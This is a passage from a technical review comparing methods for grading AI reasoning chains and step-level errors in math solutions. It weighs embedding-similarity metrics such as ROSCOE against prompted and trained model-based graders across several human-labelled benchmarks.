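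A different score comes first on each of the five datasets, and two of the five winners do not compare embeddings. The five best values average 0.24, but each winning score averages between 0.03 and 0.11 across all five datasets. The highest average for any reference-free ROSCOE score is 0.12, from Info-Step with the fine-tuned encoder. Ignoring ties, a D of 0.12 means that the score orders about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

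On GSM8K, Perplexity-Chain has the strongest correlation with overall quality, but in the wrong direction (D = −0.33). It gives higher scores to text to which GPT-2 assigns higher probability, so the annotators tended to prefer the less predictable chains.

The reference-free scores are weak at detecting missing steps, as they were on the planted errors, and missing steps are the most common fault in these data. Info-Step has a D of 0.60 for missing steps on ESNLI, but the highest significant values on the other datasets are 0.35 on GSM8K, 0.21 on DROP and 0.19 on SemEval. On CosmosQA, no score has a significant positive correlation with missing steps.

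A chain can score well despite a factual error when it keeps the problem's wording. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two subs at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each. The chain adds the three prices without doubling them and gets $10, yet its Faithfulness-Token score is 0.801, among the highest in the set. All the prices appear in the problem, so the chain looks well grounded even though it ignores the quantities.

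### Scores that use a reference chain

GSM8K and ESNLI come with solutions or explanations written by people, which Golovneva and colleagues used as references. These references make a great difference on GSM8K. The Hallucination score with the original SimCSE encoder has a D of 0.81 for overall quality, compared with 0.59 for ROUGE-L and 0.51 for BERTScore, and a D of 0.90 for missing steps. This is the best evidence that embedding similarity can agree with people about real chains. It is stronger evidence than the perfect values on planted errors, because the good chains here are not copies of the reference.

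Fine-tuning the encoder made this result worse. With the fine-tuned version, the Hallucination score's D for overall quality falls from 0.81 to 0.47.

The values may be high because the scores partly check the final answer. Golovneva and colleagues treat the answer as the chain's last step, and the GSM8K chains end with a short line such as "A: 18". If the reference ends with a similar line, a wrong answer produces a poorly matched step, and the Hallucination score depends on the worst-matched step. Encoders also distinguish bare numbers from one another better than numbers inside a sentence, as the work on financial questions found.

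On ESNLI, the highest D with a reference is only 0.43, from Reasoning Alignment with all-mpnet-base-v2. The references may partly explain this low value, since *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* describes evidence that human-written explanations in several datasets leave out information needed to justify the answer.

The choice of score also matters with references, though less than without them. The Hallucination score that reached 0.81 on GSM8K has a D of only 0.19 on ESNLI. Reasoning Alignment with SimCSE is a safer choice, with 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.37 on ESNLI.

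### GPT-4 on the same ratings

In *SOCREVAL*, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) had GPT-4 rate the chains from four of the five sets. They left out SemEval because its annotations were not public. They gave GPT-4 the problem, the chain and one worked example, but no reference chain. In the basic prompt, they asked for a rating from 1 to 5 in almost the same words that the human annotators had seen.

He et al. then tried adding three instructions to the prompt, inspired by the Socratic method of teaching through questions. They told GPT-4 to consider both the explanation and the answer, to write an analysis of the chain before rating it, and to give its own answer to the question first. The full version, called SocREval, combines all three.

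| Grader | GSM8K | ESNLI | DROP | CosmosQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE with references, best score | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| ROSCOE without references, best score | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, considers explanation and answer | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4, analyses first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
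| GPT-4, answers first | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, all three (SocREval) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The comparison favors ROSCOE, because He and colleagues chose its best score separately for each dataset, using the same human ratings they tested it against. A single reference-free score fixed in advance would have averaged at most 0.13 on these four sets, about a third of what GPT-4 reached with the basic prompt. He and colleagues also chose among prompts on the same data, but there were far fewer prompts than ROSCOE scores. Rewording the full prompt five times barely changed the result, which averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

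GPT-4 is at a further disadvantage because its whole-number ratings often tie, which lowers Somers' D. ROSCOE's scores have many decimal places and rarely tie.

With references, the comparison is closer. SocREval is clearly ahead on ESNLI, but its lead on GSM8K is only 0.01. GPT-4 with the basic prompt does worse than Reasoning Alignment with SimCSE on both datasets. A good reference can therefore help more than a stronger grader with a simple prompt.

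Prompting GPT-4 to answer the question first helps most on GSM8K, where it can compare its own result with the chain's, and prompting it to write an analysis helps most on ESNLI. On CosmosQA, no version of the prompt raises D by more than a few hundredths.

One GSM8K problem shows the benefit of having GPT-4 solve the problem before rating a chain. Peter has $42, and each trip to the movies costs $7 for a ticket and $7 for popcorn. The chain subtracts $14 for popcorn, divides the remaining $28 by the ticket price and gets four trips. The human rating was 2, but GPT-4 gave the chain a 5 with the basic prompt. When GPT-4 first worked out that each trip costs $14 and Peter can go three times, it gave the chain a 2.

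GPT-4 also gave low ratings to a correct chain. In another problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. The chain correctly gets 5 points for the second half and 9 in total, and its human rating was 5. When GPT-4 wrote an analysis first, it wrote that the second half should be 5 points, as the chain already had, and rated the chain 2. When it answered first, it also got 9 points but rated the chain 1.

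He and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the basic prompt tended to overrate chains with wrong answers, and that the full SocREval prompt reduced this tendency. SocREval still matched the annotators' ratings exactly for only 52% of the chains, compared with 48% for the basic prompt. Its average error was 0.68 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.91 for the basic prompt. Such a grader is more reliable for ranking chains than for deciding whether a particular chain deserves a 3 or a 4.

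Averaged over the four sets, ROSCOE's best scores were higher than SocREval's for redundancy (0.69 compared with 0.34), hallucination (0.54 compared with 0.43) and grammar (0.44 compared with −0.03). SocREval did better on missing steps (0.52 compared with 0.33) and factual errors (0.53 compared with 0.40). The ROSCOE values come from whichever of its scores did best for each error type and dataset. For SocREval, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for an overall rating, so the result doesn't show how well it would find redundancy if asked to.

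GPT-4's training data may have included some of these public problems. He et al. argue that the large gains from better prompts make this less of a concern. But if GPT-4 had memorized an answer, a prompt that told it to answer first would help it use that memory, so the gains don't rule out memorization. The test also used GPT-4 to grade the output of weaker models, and He et al. leave open whether it could grade its own reasoning chains.

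### What an overall rating measures

Annotators rated overall quality on a single scale from "incomprehensible and wrong" to "clear and correct", which combined clarity and correctness in one number. Their instructions also told them to reward a correct answer. On GSM8K, He and colleagues found that chains with correct answers typically received high ratings and chains with wrong answers noticeably lower ones. A grader that only compared the final answer with an answer key would probably correlate well with these ratings, but it would miss every faulty chain that ends in the right answer.

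SocREval's success may come partly from checking the final answer, which it can do because it answers the question first. The same may be true of ROSCOE's reference-based scores. In both cases, a high D on GSM8K is weaker evidence that the grader can find a bad step in a chain whose answer is correct.

He and colleagues also measured how the annotators' error labels correlate with their overall ratings. Averaged over the four sets, missing steps had the strongest correlation, at 0.49, followed by coherence, at 0.44. But annotators marked a missing step when the chain lacked something needed to reach the correct answer, so this label is connected to the answer.

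These correlations largely follow how common each type of error is, so they can't show how harshly the annotators judged a single error of that type. On GSM8K, missing steps occur in 81 chains and have a correlation of 0.73, while commonsense errors occur in 58 and have a correlation of 0.53. Arithmetic errors occur in only 7, so their correlation of 0.06 doesn't show that the annotators hardly cared about arithmetic.

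It is also hard to tell how much fluency affects the ratings. Annotators were instructed to judge coherence by whether a response was understandable and free of contradictions, even if it failed to address the problem. On GSM8K, coherence ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings of overall quality. Annotators may have rewarded chains that read well, but a wrong step can also make a chain harder to follow, which could lower both ratings. MarODE's comparison with human ratings has a similar problem because its raters judged clarity and support in chains that were mostly sound.

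### Comparing steps with an expert's chain

People can judge how well a chain's steps match an expert's instead of giving the chain a single overall rating. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for geolocation, the task of working out where a photograph was taken. Three top players of GeoGuessr, a game based on this task, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 street scenes; one of the players was the 2025 world champion. A typical step names a clue, such as the shape of a roadside post, and the countries where it occurs.

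To grade a chain, a human expert compares each of its steps with all the steps of the reference chain and averages the results to get the precision. The expert then compares each reference step with all the steps of the chain in the same way to get the recall. The final grade, F1, combines the two. The procedure resembles ROSCOE's two-way comparison of steps, except that a person judges each match. No expert graded a chain they had written.

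Talreja and colleagues compared three automatic methods with the human grades:

- A small language model, Qwen3-4B, rates how well each step matches the other chain, on a scale up to 100.
- Each step is reduced to one to three short key points. A sentence encoder embeds them, and the method applies a threshold to the cosine between each pair.
- A larger model that can process images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, checks the chain against the photograph, and a language model then estimates precision and recall.

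On 225 pairs of chains, the first method's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the human grades, the second's 0.68 and the third's 0.50. These values are not comparable with Somers' D, because Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. On average, the first method was off by about 12 points out of 100 and the second by about 13.

Cosine similarity did almost as well as a language model here, partly because the human graders were judging how closely two chains matched, which is what a similarity score is meant to measure. They were not checking whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Talreja and colleagues had also tuned the thresholds to agree with human grades, and the language model was small.

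The mix of chains made the task easier for all three methods. A third of the pairs compared two experts' chains, a third used chains by vision models, and a third used chains that a language model had invented from the place's name without seeing the photograph. The invented chains were usually much less similar to the experts' chains, so a method could get a fair correlation just by distinguishing them from the others.

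The third method did worst even though its input included the photograph. Talreja and colleagues also changed how this method compared the chains. To save computation, it estimated precision and recall in a single request instead of judging one step at a time, so its result doesn't show that the image was unhelpful.

Scoring against a single reference can heavily penalize a sound alternative, as the experts' chains show. When Talreja and colleagues used the first method to compare the three experts' chains with one another, the average F1 was only about 57 out of 100, while a paraphrase of the reference scored 98. The experts had often relied on different clues, but all three named the right country for at least 90% of the photographs.

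## Finding errors in mathematical solutions: similarity scores against model-based graders

Similarity scores are better suited to comparing a reasoning chain with an expert's than to finding errors, because a wrong step in a mathematical solution can look almost exactly like a right one. The methods that compete with ROSCOE at finding errors use inference models or large language models to estimate something closer to correctness.

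### ReCEval: entailment and information gain

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats a reasoning chain as an informal proof. Its metric, ReCEval, first splits each step into claims and sorts them into premises and a conclusion. In the step "each of the 3 boxes holds 12 pencils, so there are 36 pencils", the conclusion is "there are 36 pencils".

ReCEval's correctness scores come mainly from a natural language inference model. Within a step, ReCEval uses the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. Across steps, it uses 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts a sentence of the source or an earlier conclusion. ROSCOE's two inference scores are also based on contradiction. Entailment is a stricter requirement, because an invented claim may not follow from anything even if it contradicts nothing.

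The informativeness score measures how much each step helps a language model predict the chain's answer:

Information gain of step i = log P(answer | steps 1 to i) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i−1)

If the first step of a chain raises the probability of the chain's final answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the next step only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.4 and the gain is 0. The gain is calculated for the answer the chain gives, whether or not that answer is right. The step "3 × 12 = 38 pencils in all" would therefore count as informative in a chain that ends in 32, and only the correctness scores could penalize it.

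For each kind of score, a chain receives the score of its worst step. Prasad and colleagues found positive information gain at every step in 72.7% of human-written chains from EntailmentBank, but in only 35% to 39% of chains to which they had added an uninformative step.

The ReCEval paper compared its metrics with ROSCOE on planted errors in EntailmentBank and on the GSM8K and DROP chains that Golovneva and colleagues had labelled. The table gives Somers' D for the best score of each metric. ROSCOE's figures cover its embedding and inference scores.

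| Chains | Error or rating | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | hallucination | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| EntailmentBank | negation | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| EntailmentBank | swapped steps | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| EntailmentBank | step repeated word for word | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| EntailmentBank | step repeated as a paraphrase | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| EntailmentBank | irrelevant sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | overall quality | 0.28 | 0.36 |
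| GSM8K | redundancy | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| DROP | overall quality | 0.20 | 0.22 |

ROSCOE still leads on exact repetition, where similarity is the right thing to measure. Its lead on arithmetic means little, because only seven of the GSM8K chains contain an arithmetic error. Prasad and colleagues did not design ReCEval for arithmetic and suggest using a calculator for it.

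ReCEval's advantage is clearest on the planted hallucinations. Its advantage on overall quality is smaller than it appears in the table, because Prasad and colleagues ran ROSCOE's similarity scores only with the fine-tuned encoder and left out ROSCOE's language scores. Repetition-Step with the original SimCSE encoder has a D of 0.32 for overall quality on GSM8K, and the Grammar score has a D of 0.22 on DROP. When these scores are included, ReCEval's lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04 on GSM8K and disappears on DROP.

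Another experiment used the metrics to choose among 20 solutions that a model had written for each GSM8K problem. Taking the model's most probable solution gave the right answer for 17.3% of problems. Choosing with ROSCOE's embedding scores other than repetition raised this to 17.8%, with its repetition scores to 18.6%, with its inference scores to 19.0%, and with ReCEval to 20.5%. The gains were all small, but the scores based on inference did better than those based on similarity.

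The inference model isn't essential to the method. Prasad and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3.5 on 50 chains, prompting GPT-3.5 for a probability of entailment, and got much the same correlations.

### Prompted graders

A prompted grader checks a whole solution for errors in one request. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, the one for ProcessBench. The model receives the problem and the solution, with the solution's paragraphs numbered from 0. It must review the paragraphs one by one and return the number of the first one that contains an error, or −1 if it finds none.

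Prompts differ in whether they have the grader solve the problem itself. Another prompt in the same paper, for a different test, forbids the model to solve the problem, whereas SocREval has GPT-4 answer the question before rating a reasoning chain.

Such a grader returns a verdict, not a score on a scale. Researchers can't vary a cut-off to measure how well it ranks solutions, so they usually report its accuracy or F1 rather than AUC.

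### How trained step graders work

A trained step grader, or process reward model, starts as an ordinary language model. Its last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a small one that outputs a probability for each of a few labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect". They usually read this output at the last token of each step, where the model has processed the problem and the solution so far. Training on labelled steps raises the probability of the right label.

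The grader gives each step a number, and a cut-off turns these numbers into a prediction. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step with a value below 0.5 as the location of the error, and a solution with no such step as correct. Values of 0.96, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.72 would put the error in the third step.

The meaning of a trained grader's score depends on its training labels. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity labels, which record a person's judgment of whether a step is correct, from utility labels, which record the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. In Math-Shepherd, the best-known collection of utility labels, a model continues the solution eight times from each step, and the step gets a positive label if any continuation ends in the right answer.

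Utility labels are easy to produce because they require only an answer key. But a model can recover from a false step, and the step then gets a positive label. Lee and Hockenmaier cite experiments in which graders trained on utility labels were much worse at judging validity than graders built from the same model but trained on validity labels. Training only on examples where the two methods agreed produced a strong grader.

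### ReasonEval

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, turned this kind of model into an evaluation metric called ReasonEval. It assigns probabilities to three labels for each step:

- positive: the step is correct and helps to solve the problem
- neutral: the step is correct but makes no progress
- negative: the step is incorrect

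Two scores follow from these probabilities:

Validity of step i = p_positive + p_neutral

Redundancy of step i = p_neutral

A solution's validity score is the lowest among its steps, and its redundancy score is the highest. A high redundancy score is bad here, unlike in ROSCOE.

The faulty pencil solution can illustrate the scoring, using invented probabilities. ReasonEval might give "3 × 12 = 38 pencils in all" probabilities of 0.10 for positive, 0.05 for neutral and 0.85 for negative, and give "38 − 6 = 32 pencils left" 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The steps' validity scores are then 0.15 and 0.70, and the solution gets the lower, 0.15. Their redundancy scores are 0.05 and 0.10, and the solution gets the higher, 0.10. Xia and colleagues set the cut-offs at 0.5 for validity and 0.15 for redundancy, so ReasonEval would report an invalid step but no redundant one.

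Xia and colleagues trained seven versions of ReasonEval from different open models, six with 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. They trained them on PRM800K, which has about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH.

They report that taking the minimum over steps worked far better than averaging, but the printed figures don't establish this. The minimum column is identical to the AUCs for single steps, which involve no aggregation. For all seven models, the arithmetic mean column matches the results of another experiment, in which validity was the probability of "positive" alone. This looks like a copying error. Only the geometric mean column seems usable. For six of the seven models, its values are 0.5 to 6 points lower than the solution-level AUCs in the paper's main results.

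### MR-MATH and MR-GSM8K

For MR-MATH, Xia and colleagues collected solutions to MATH problems by two families of open mathematical models, Abel and WizardMath. Undergraduates with a solid mathematical background looked for the first error in each solution. All 159 solutions reach the right final answer, but 83 contain an invalid step and 76 do not. A grader therefore cannot identify the flawed solutions by checking the final answer, whereas checking it may have helped both SocREval and ROSCOE's reference-based scores on the human-rated GSM8K chains.

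A second part tests redundancy. It has 150 solutions with a redundant step and 150 without, all from the test portion of PRM800K.

The table shows how well each grader separated faulty solutions from sound ones. F1 combines precision (the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives it detects). The F1 scores in the table are averages of the scores for the faulty and sound classes. F1 and AUC both have a maximum of 100, and an AUC of 50 is equivalent to chance.

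| Grader | Invalid: F1 | Invalid: AUC | Redundant: F1 | Redundant: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, alignment family | 48.2 | 57.5 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| ROSCOE, similarity family | 51.6 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 59.7 | – | 53.0 | – |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.2 | – | 57.1 | – |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 70.1 | 77.3 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| ReasonEval, from Llama 2 7B | 66.7 | 79.5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
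| ReasonEval, from Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 85.1 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| ReasonEval, from Llemma 34B | 79.6 | 90.8 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

ROSCOE did no better than guessing at finding invalid solutions. Even the AUC of 57.5 is weak evidence that it can find them, because in a sample of 159, a score unrelated to validity would have an AUC between about 41 and 59 in 95% of cases.

Math-Shepherd and one of the ReasonEval models are both based on Mistral 7B, so the difference in their scores mainly reflects their training data. Math-Shepherd was trained on nearly six times as many labelled solutions but scored 7.8 points lower on AUC. MR-MATH is a hard test for utility labels because every flawed solution in it still reaches the right answer.

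Locating the faulty step was harder than judging the whole solution. GPT-4's F1 fell from 73.2 to 61.0, while the 34-billion-parameter ReasonEval's fell only from 79.6 to 77.5. ReasonEval tended to find more invalid steps when its starting model was better at solving MATH problems, but no such pattern appeared for redundancy.

Every method was weak at detecting redundancy. No F1 exceeded 61.6, although ReasonEval had trained on labels from the same source as the test. The labels may be part of the reason. Xia and colleagues read the label "neutral" as "correct but unhelpful", but according to Lee and Hockenmaier, the annotators of PRM800K also used it for borderline cases they were unsure about. Graders trained or tested on this label are therefore using one that mixes unhelpful steps with uncertain ones.

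Xia and colleagues then tried the same graders on MR-GSM8K, an existing set with human labels for each step. It has about 1,400 solutions to ordinary GSM8K problems and about as many solutions to reversed problems, which state the answer and ask for one of the original inputs. The model MetaMath-7B wrote all the solutions.

| Grader | Original: F1 | Original: AUC | Reversed: F1 | Reversed: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
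| ROSCOE, alignment family | 51.6 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| ROSCOE, similarity family | 49.6 | 60.1 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 81.7 | – | 72.2 | – |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 86.0 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| ReasonEval, from WizardMath 7B v1.1 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 74.4 | 86.3 |
| ReasonEval, from Llemma 34B | 81.0 | 88.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |

Math-Shepherd has an advantage here because its training data include GSM8K problems, whereas ReasonEval was trained on labels only for MATH. Even so, ReasonEval located the faulty step about as well or better. On the reversed problems, its 34-billion-parameter version had a step-level F1 of 69.3, compared with 59.6 for Math-Shepherd and 52.2 for GPT-4.

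ROSCOE again performed near chance. Xia and colleagues attribute the limits of embedding-based metrics to the diversity of steps written by different models. This diversity can't be the only cause, because a single model wrote all the solutions in MR-GSM8K.

### What the comparison tested

A simpler cause, found in the appendix, is that Xia and colleagues used only one score from each ROSCOE family: Repetition-Token for alignment and Repetition-Step for similarity. They flagged a solution if its score was below 0.025.

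Repetition scores measure how similar a solution's steps are, not whether they are valid. A Repetition-Step score of 0.025 corresponds to a cosine of 0.95, so the test in effect flagged solutions with two nearly identical steps. The faulty pencil solution would pass unless its two steps were that similar. The correct solution to the problem about Mary's potted plants would count as invalid because its Repetition-Step score is 0.001.

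The choice of cut-off affects the F1 values but not the AUCs. An AUC near 50 means no cut-off would have worked well with these two scores.

The results therefore provide no direct evidence about the other 16 ROSCOE scores. Source-Consistency, Self-Consistency and Info-Chain need no reference and are more plausible error detectors. The Hallucination score needs a reference, but the written solutions in MATH could have served as one. Xia and colleagues rejected references as unreliable because a problem can have many correct solutions.

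Earlier results make it unlikely that the omitted reference-free scores would have closed the gap. On the human-rated GSM8K chains, the best reference-free score for overall quality was Repetition-Step itself, with a D of 0.32, roughly equivalent to an AUC of 66. Source-Consistency reached about 56, and Info-Chain with the fine-tuned encoder did no better.

The comparison is less settled for scores that use a reference. The Hallucination score's best D on those GSM8K chains, 0.81, corresponds to an AUC of roughly 90, close to ReasonEval's 90.8 on MR-MATH. But the GSM8K task may have been easier because some chains had wrong final answers, which no MR-MATH solution has.

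The redundancy half of the test is fairer to ROSCOE, since repetition is one form of redundancy, but the match is still imperfect. Xia and colleagues found that Abel's solutions often begin by restating the problem, which ReasonEval treats as redundant. ROSCOE's repetition scores compare steps only with each other, so they can't detect a step that copies the problem.

Xia and colleagues used the 34-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval to estimate what share of a model's correct answers rest on a flawed solution. It estimated 29.8% and 31.3% for two 13-billion-parameter models, while human checks gave 29.2% and 28.3%. This close agreement is not an independent test, because they had lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 for this purpose, partly on the basis of the same human checks.

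### Step-level error detection in 2025 and 2026

Later tests are harder, and ReasonEval does worse on them. ProcessBench requires a grader to identify the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a grader can't make up for missed errors by approving nearly every solution. On the GSM8K part, the 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval located 26.1% of the first errors and passed 95.3% of the sound solutions, which gives an F1 of 41.0.

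*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on nine types of error in 6,216 solutions. GPT-4o introduced most of the errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. On the combined score, where random guessing gets 50, the two ReasonEval models scored 60.1 and 60.5, the best models 68.8 and people 83.8. Redundant steps remained difficult to detect, with the larger ReasonEval scoring 54.8, the best model 68.5 and people 80.2.

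Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, moved to solutions that leading models wrote for recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematical experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Under their strict rule, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Both steps of the faulty pencil solution would therefore be wrong, whereas ROSCOE's annotators would have marked an arithmetic error only in the first.

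The table gives results for locating the first error on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, and the combined score on PRMBench. Most of the ProcessBench figures come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

| Grader | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | trained | 31.5 | 47.0 | – |
| ReasonEval, 7B | trained | 41.0 | 60.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | trained | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
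| GPRM, 14B | trained, writes an analysis | 75.8 | 74.6 | – |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | prompted | 58.0 | – | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 61.9 | 66.8 | – |
| o1-mini | prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | prompted | – | – | 69.7 |

Two graders that looked capable on ProcessBench failed on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct when they could not follow the mathematics. The same researchers classify MR-MATH and MR-GSM8K as easy, so the high values on those benchmarks don't show that ReasonEval could check olympiad proofs.

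GPT-5 located errors better when it labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first step it marked wrong. Its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The same change helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but hurt several weaker models. Longer reasoning also helped. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its step-labelling score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over several quick judgements made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

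GPRM is one of several newer step graders that write out an analysis before judging a step. For each step, its input includes its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later ones. The later steps can help because a step that looks mistaken may be corrected further on in the solution. Zhang and colleagues found that their grader misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

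GPRM's high PRMBench score may partly reflect its training. Zhang and colleagues trained it on solutions with planted errors, and then on difficult examples from PRM800K. PRMBench consists largely of PRM800K solutions with planted errors. ROSCOE's fine-tuned encoder had a similar advantage on ROSCOE's own diagnostic datasets, though in that case exactly the same rules produced the errors in the training and test data.

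Conversely, a mistake can look plausible until a later step makes its consequences visible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, address this problem with a method that needs no training. A language model checks whether each step follows from what came before and can support the next one. If it finds a fault, it tries repairing several candidate steps to see which repair removes the fault.

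On 400 GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, the new method raised the share of first errors that Qwen2.5-72B located from 65.7% to 76.8%, but lowered its accuracy on sound solutions from 93.3% to 90.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 still located 80.7% of first errors, and its accuracy on sound solutions rose from 79.3% to 95.3%. Medical reasoning was much harder, and on chains with planted errors the method located between 27% and 42% of first errors, depending on the model.

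A grader can correctly reject an advanced proof for the wrong reason, so its reasons need checking as well as its verdict. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts label 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral problems. They first scored graders only on whether they accepted or rejected each proof correctly, then also required them to locate the error and explain it in agreement with the experts.

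| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, with the right reasons | F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

The proofs are harder to judge than ordinary output partly because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept those on which a model's repeated checks had disagreed. The choice of grader matters less for ordinary competition problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, though less consistent between runs. With better prompts, a 35-billion-parameter model performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

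Training on expert labels still helps. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded it for giving the right reasons. They ran the model eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On a held-out set, the model's F1 for accepting or rejecting proofs was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5.

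Model-based graders can also separate correct from incorrect proofs at research level. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 proof tasks from theoretical computer science, reports an AUC of 0.854 to 0.896 for critiques by a different model. ROSCOE's repetition scores had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.60 on school and competition problems.

None of these newer comparisons includes ROSCOE, so its other scores have not been directly measured on them. The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier does not include sentence similarity among its eight types of metrics for reasoning chains, which are rules, a model's uncertainty, information gain, inference models, trained step graders, prompted graders, graders that write a rationale before scoring, and language models trained to estimate the chance of success.

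The survey's metrics list includes ROSCOE only for its two contradiction scores, under inference models. It includes ReCEval under both inference models and information gain. The survey also reports that, on chains for commonsense questions, an inference model was good at judging whether a step agreed with the source but more than 10 points behind prompted graders at judging whether it was valid. The survey separately lists Golovneva and colleagues' human-labelled chains among the datasets for testing other metrics.

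## Solutions written by different models

Xia and colleagues developed ReasonEval partly because they believed embedding-based methods have "limitations in handling diverse reasoning steps from various models". If they are right, ROSCOE could rank one model above another because of how the models lay out their solutions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. MR-MATH has solutions from two model families, but they report only pooled results. ROSCOE was also close to chance on MR-GSM8K, even though a single model wrote all the solutions in that dataset.

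ROSCOE's human-rated chains could not have revealed the problem, because each dataset contains chains from only one model. Golovneva and colleagues took all their GSM8K chains from 175b_verification and used GPT-3 for the other four datasets. Every published correlation on these datasets therefore describes how well a score ranks one model's output.

### One problem in three styles

Xia and colleagues print three wrong solutions to a problem about polar coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ from the positive x-axis. The task is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, with 0 ≤ θ < 2π. The point lies on the positive y-axis, so the correct answer is (3, π/2).

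| Model | Style | Error | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on PRM800K solutions | first-person prose | finds π/2 but rejects it as out of range | (3, 5π/2) |
| Abel | five numbered steps, beginning with a restatement of the question | reads the angle as 5π/3 | (3, 5π/3) |
| WizardMath | three steps with headings | takes the angle to be 0 | (3, 0) |

A good measure of correctness would give all three a low score, but ROSCOE could score them differently for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

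Abel's first step repeats the question almost word for word. Suppose this step has an alignment value of 0.98 with the source, and the other four steps have 0.80 each. Faithfulness-Step is then 0.836, compared with 0.80 if Abel had left out the restatement. Info-Step would rise too, because the source sentences now have close matches in the chain. But Abel's second step mentions the same conversion, so the restatement could also lower Repetition-Step. ReasonEval also penalizes restatements, which is easier to defend because a restatement doesn't advance the solution.

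The number of steps affects every score that uses a maximum or minimum, so a model that writes more steps tends to lose on some scores and gain on others. WizardMath's three steps form 3 pairs, while Abel's five form 10. If an inference model wrongly labelled 1% of pairs as contradictions, and these mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 3% for WizardMath and 10% for Abel. An extra step can never raise the Redundancy score, which depends on the step least like the reference, or lower Missing Step, which depends on the closest match to each reference step.

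The way researchers split a solution into steps can also change its score. Xia and colleagues split WizardMath's solutions at the headings, which gives three steps here. Splitting at sentence-ending periods, as Golovneva and colleagues did, gives six. WizardMath states the answer (3, 0) at the end of its working and then repeats it. Both statements fall within one step when the solution is split at headings, so ROSCOE never compares them. Splitting at periods puts them in separate steps, which is likely to lower Repetition-Step.

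The prose solution contains the correct angle, π/2, but then rejects it. If a reference chain also gave θ = π/2, Missing Step would find a close match despite the rejection.

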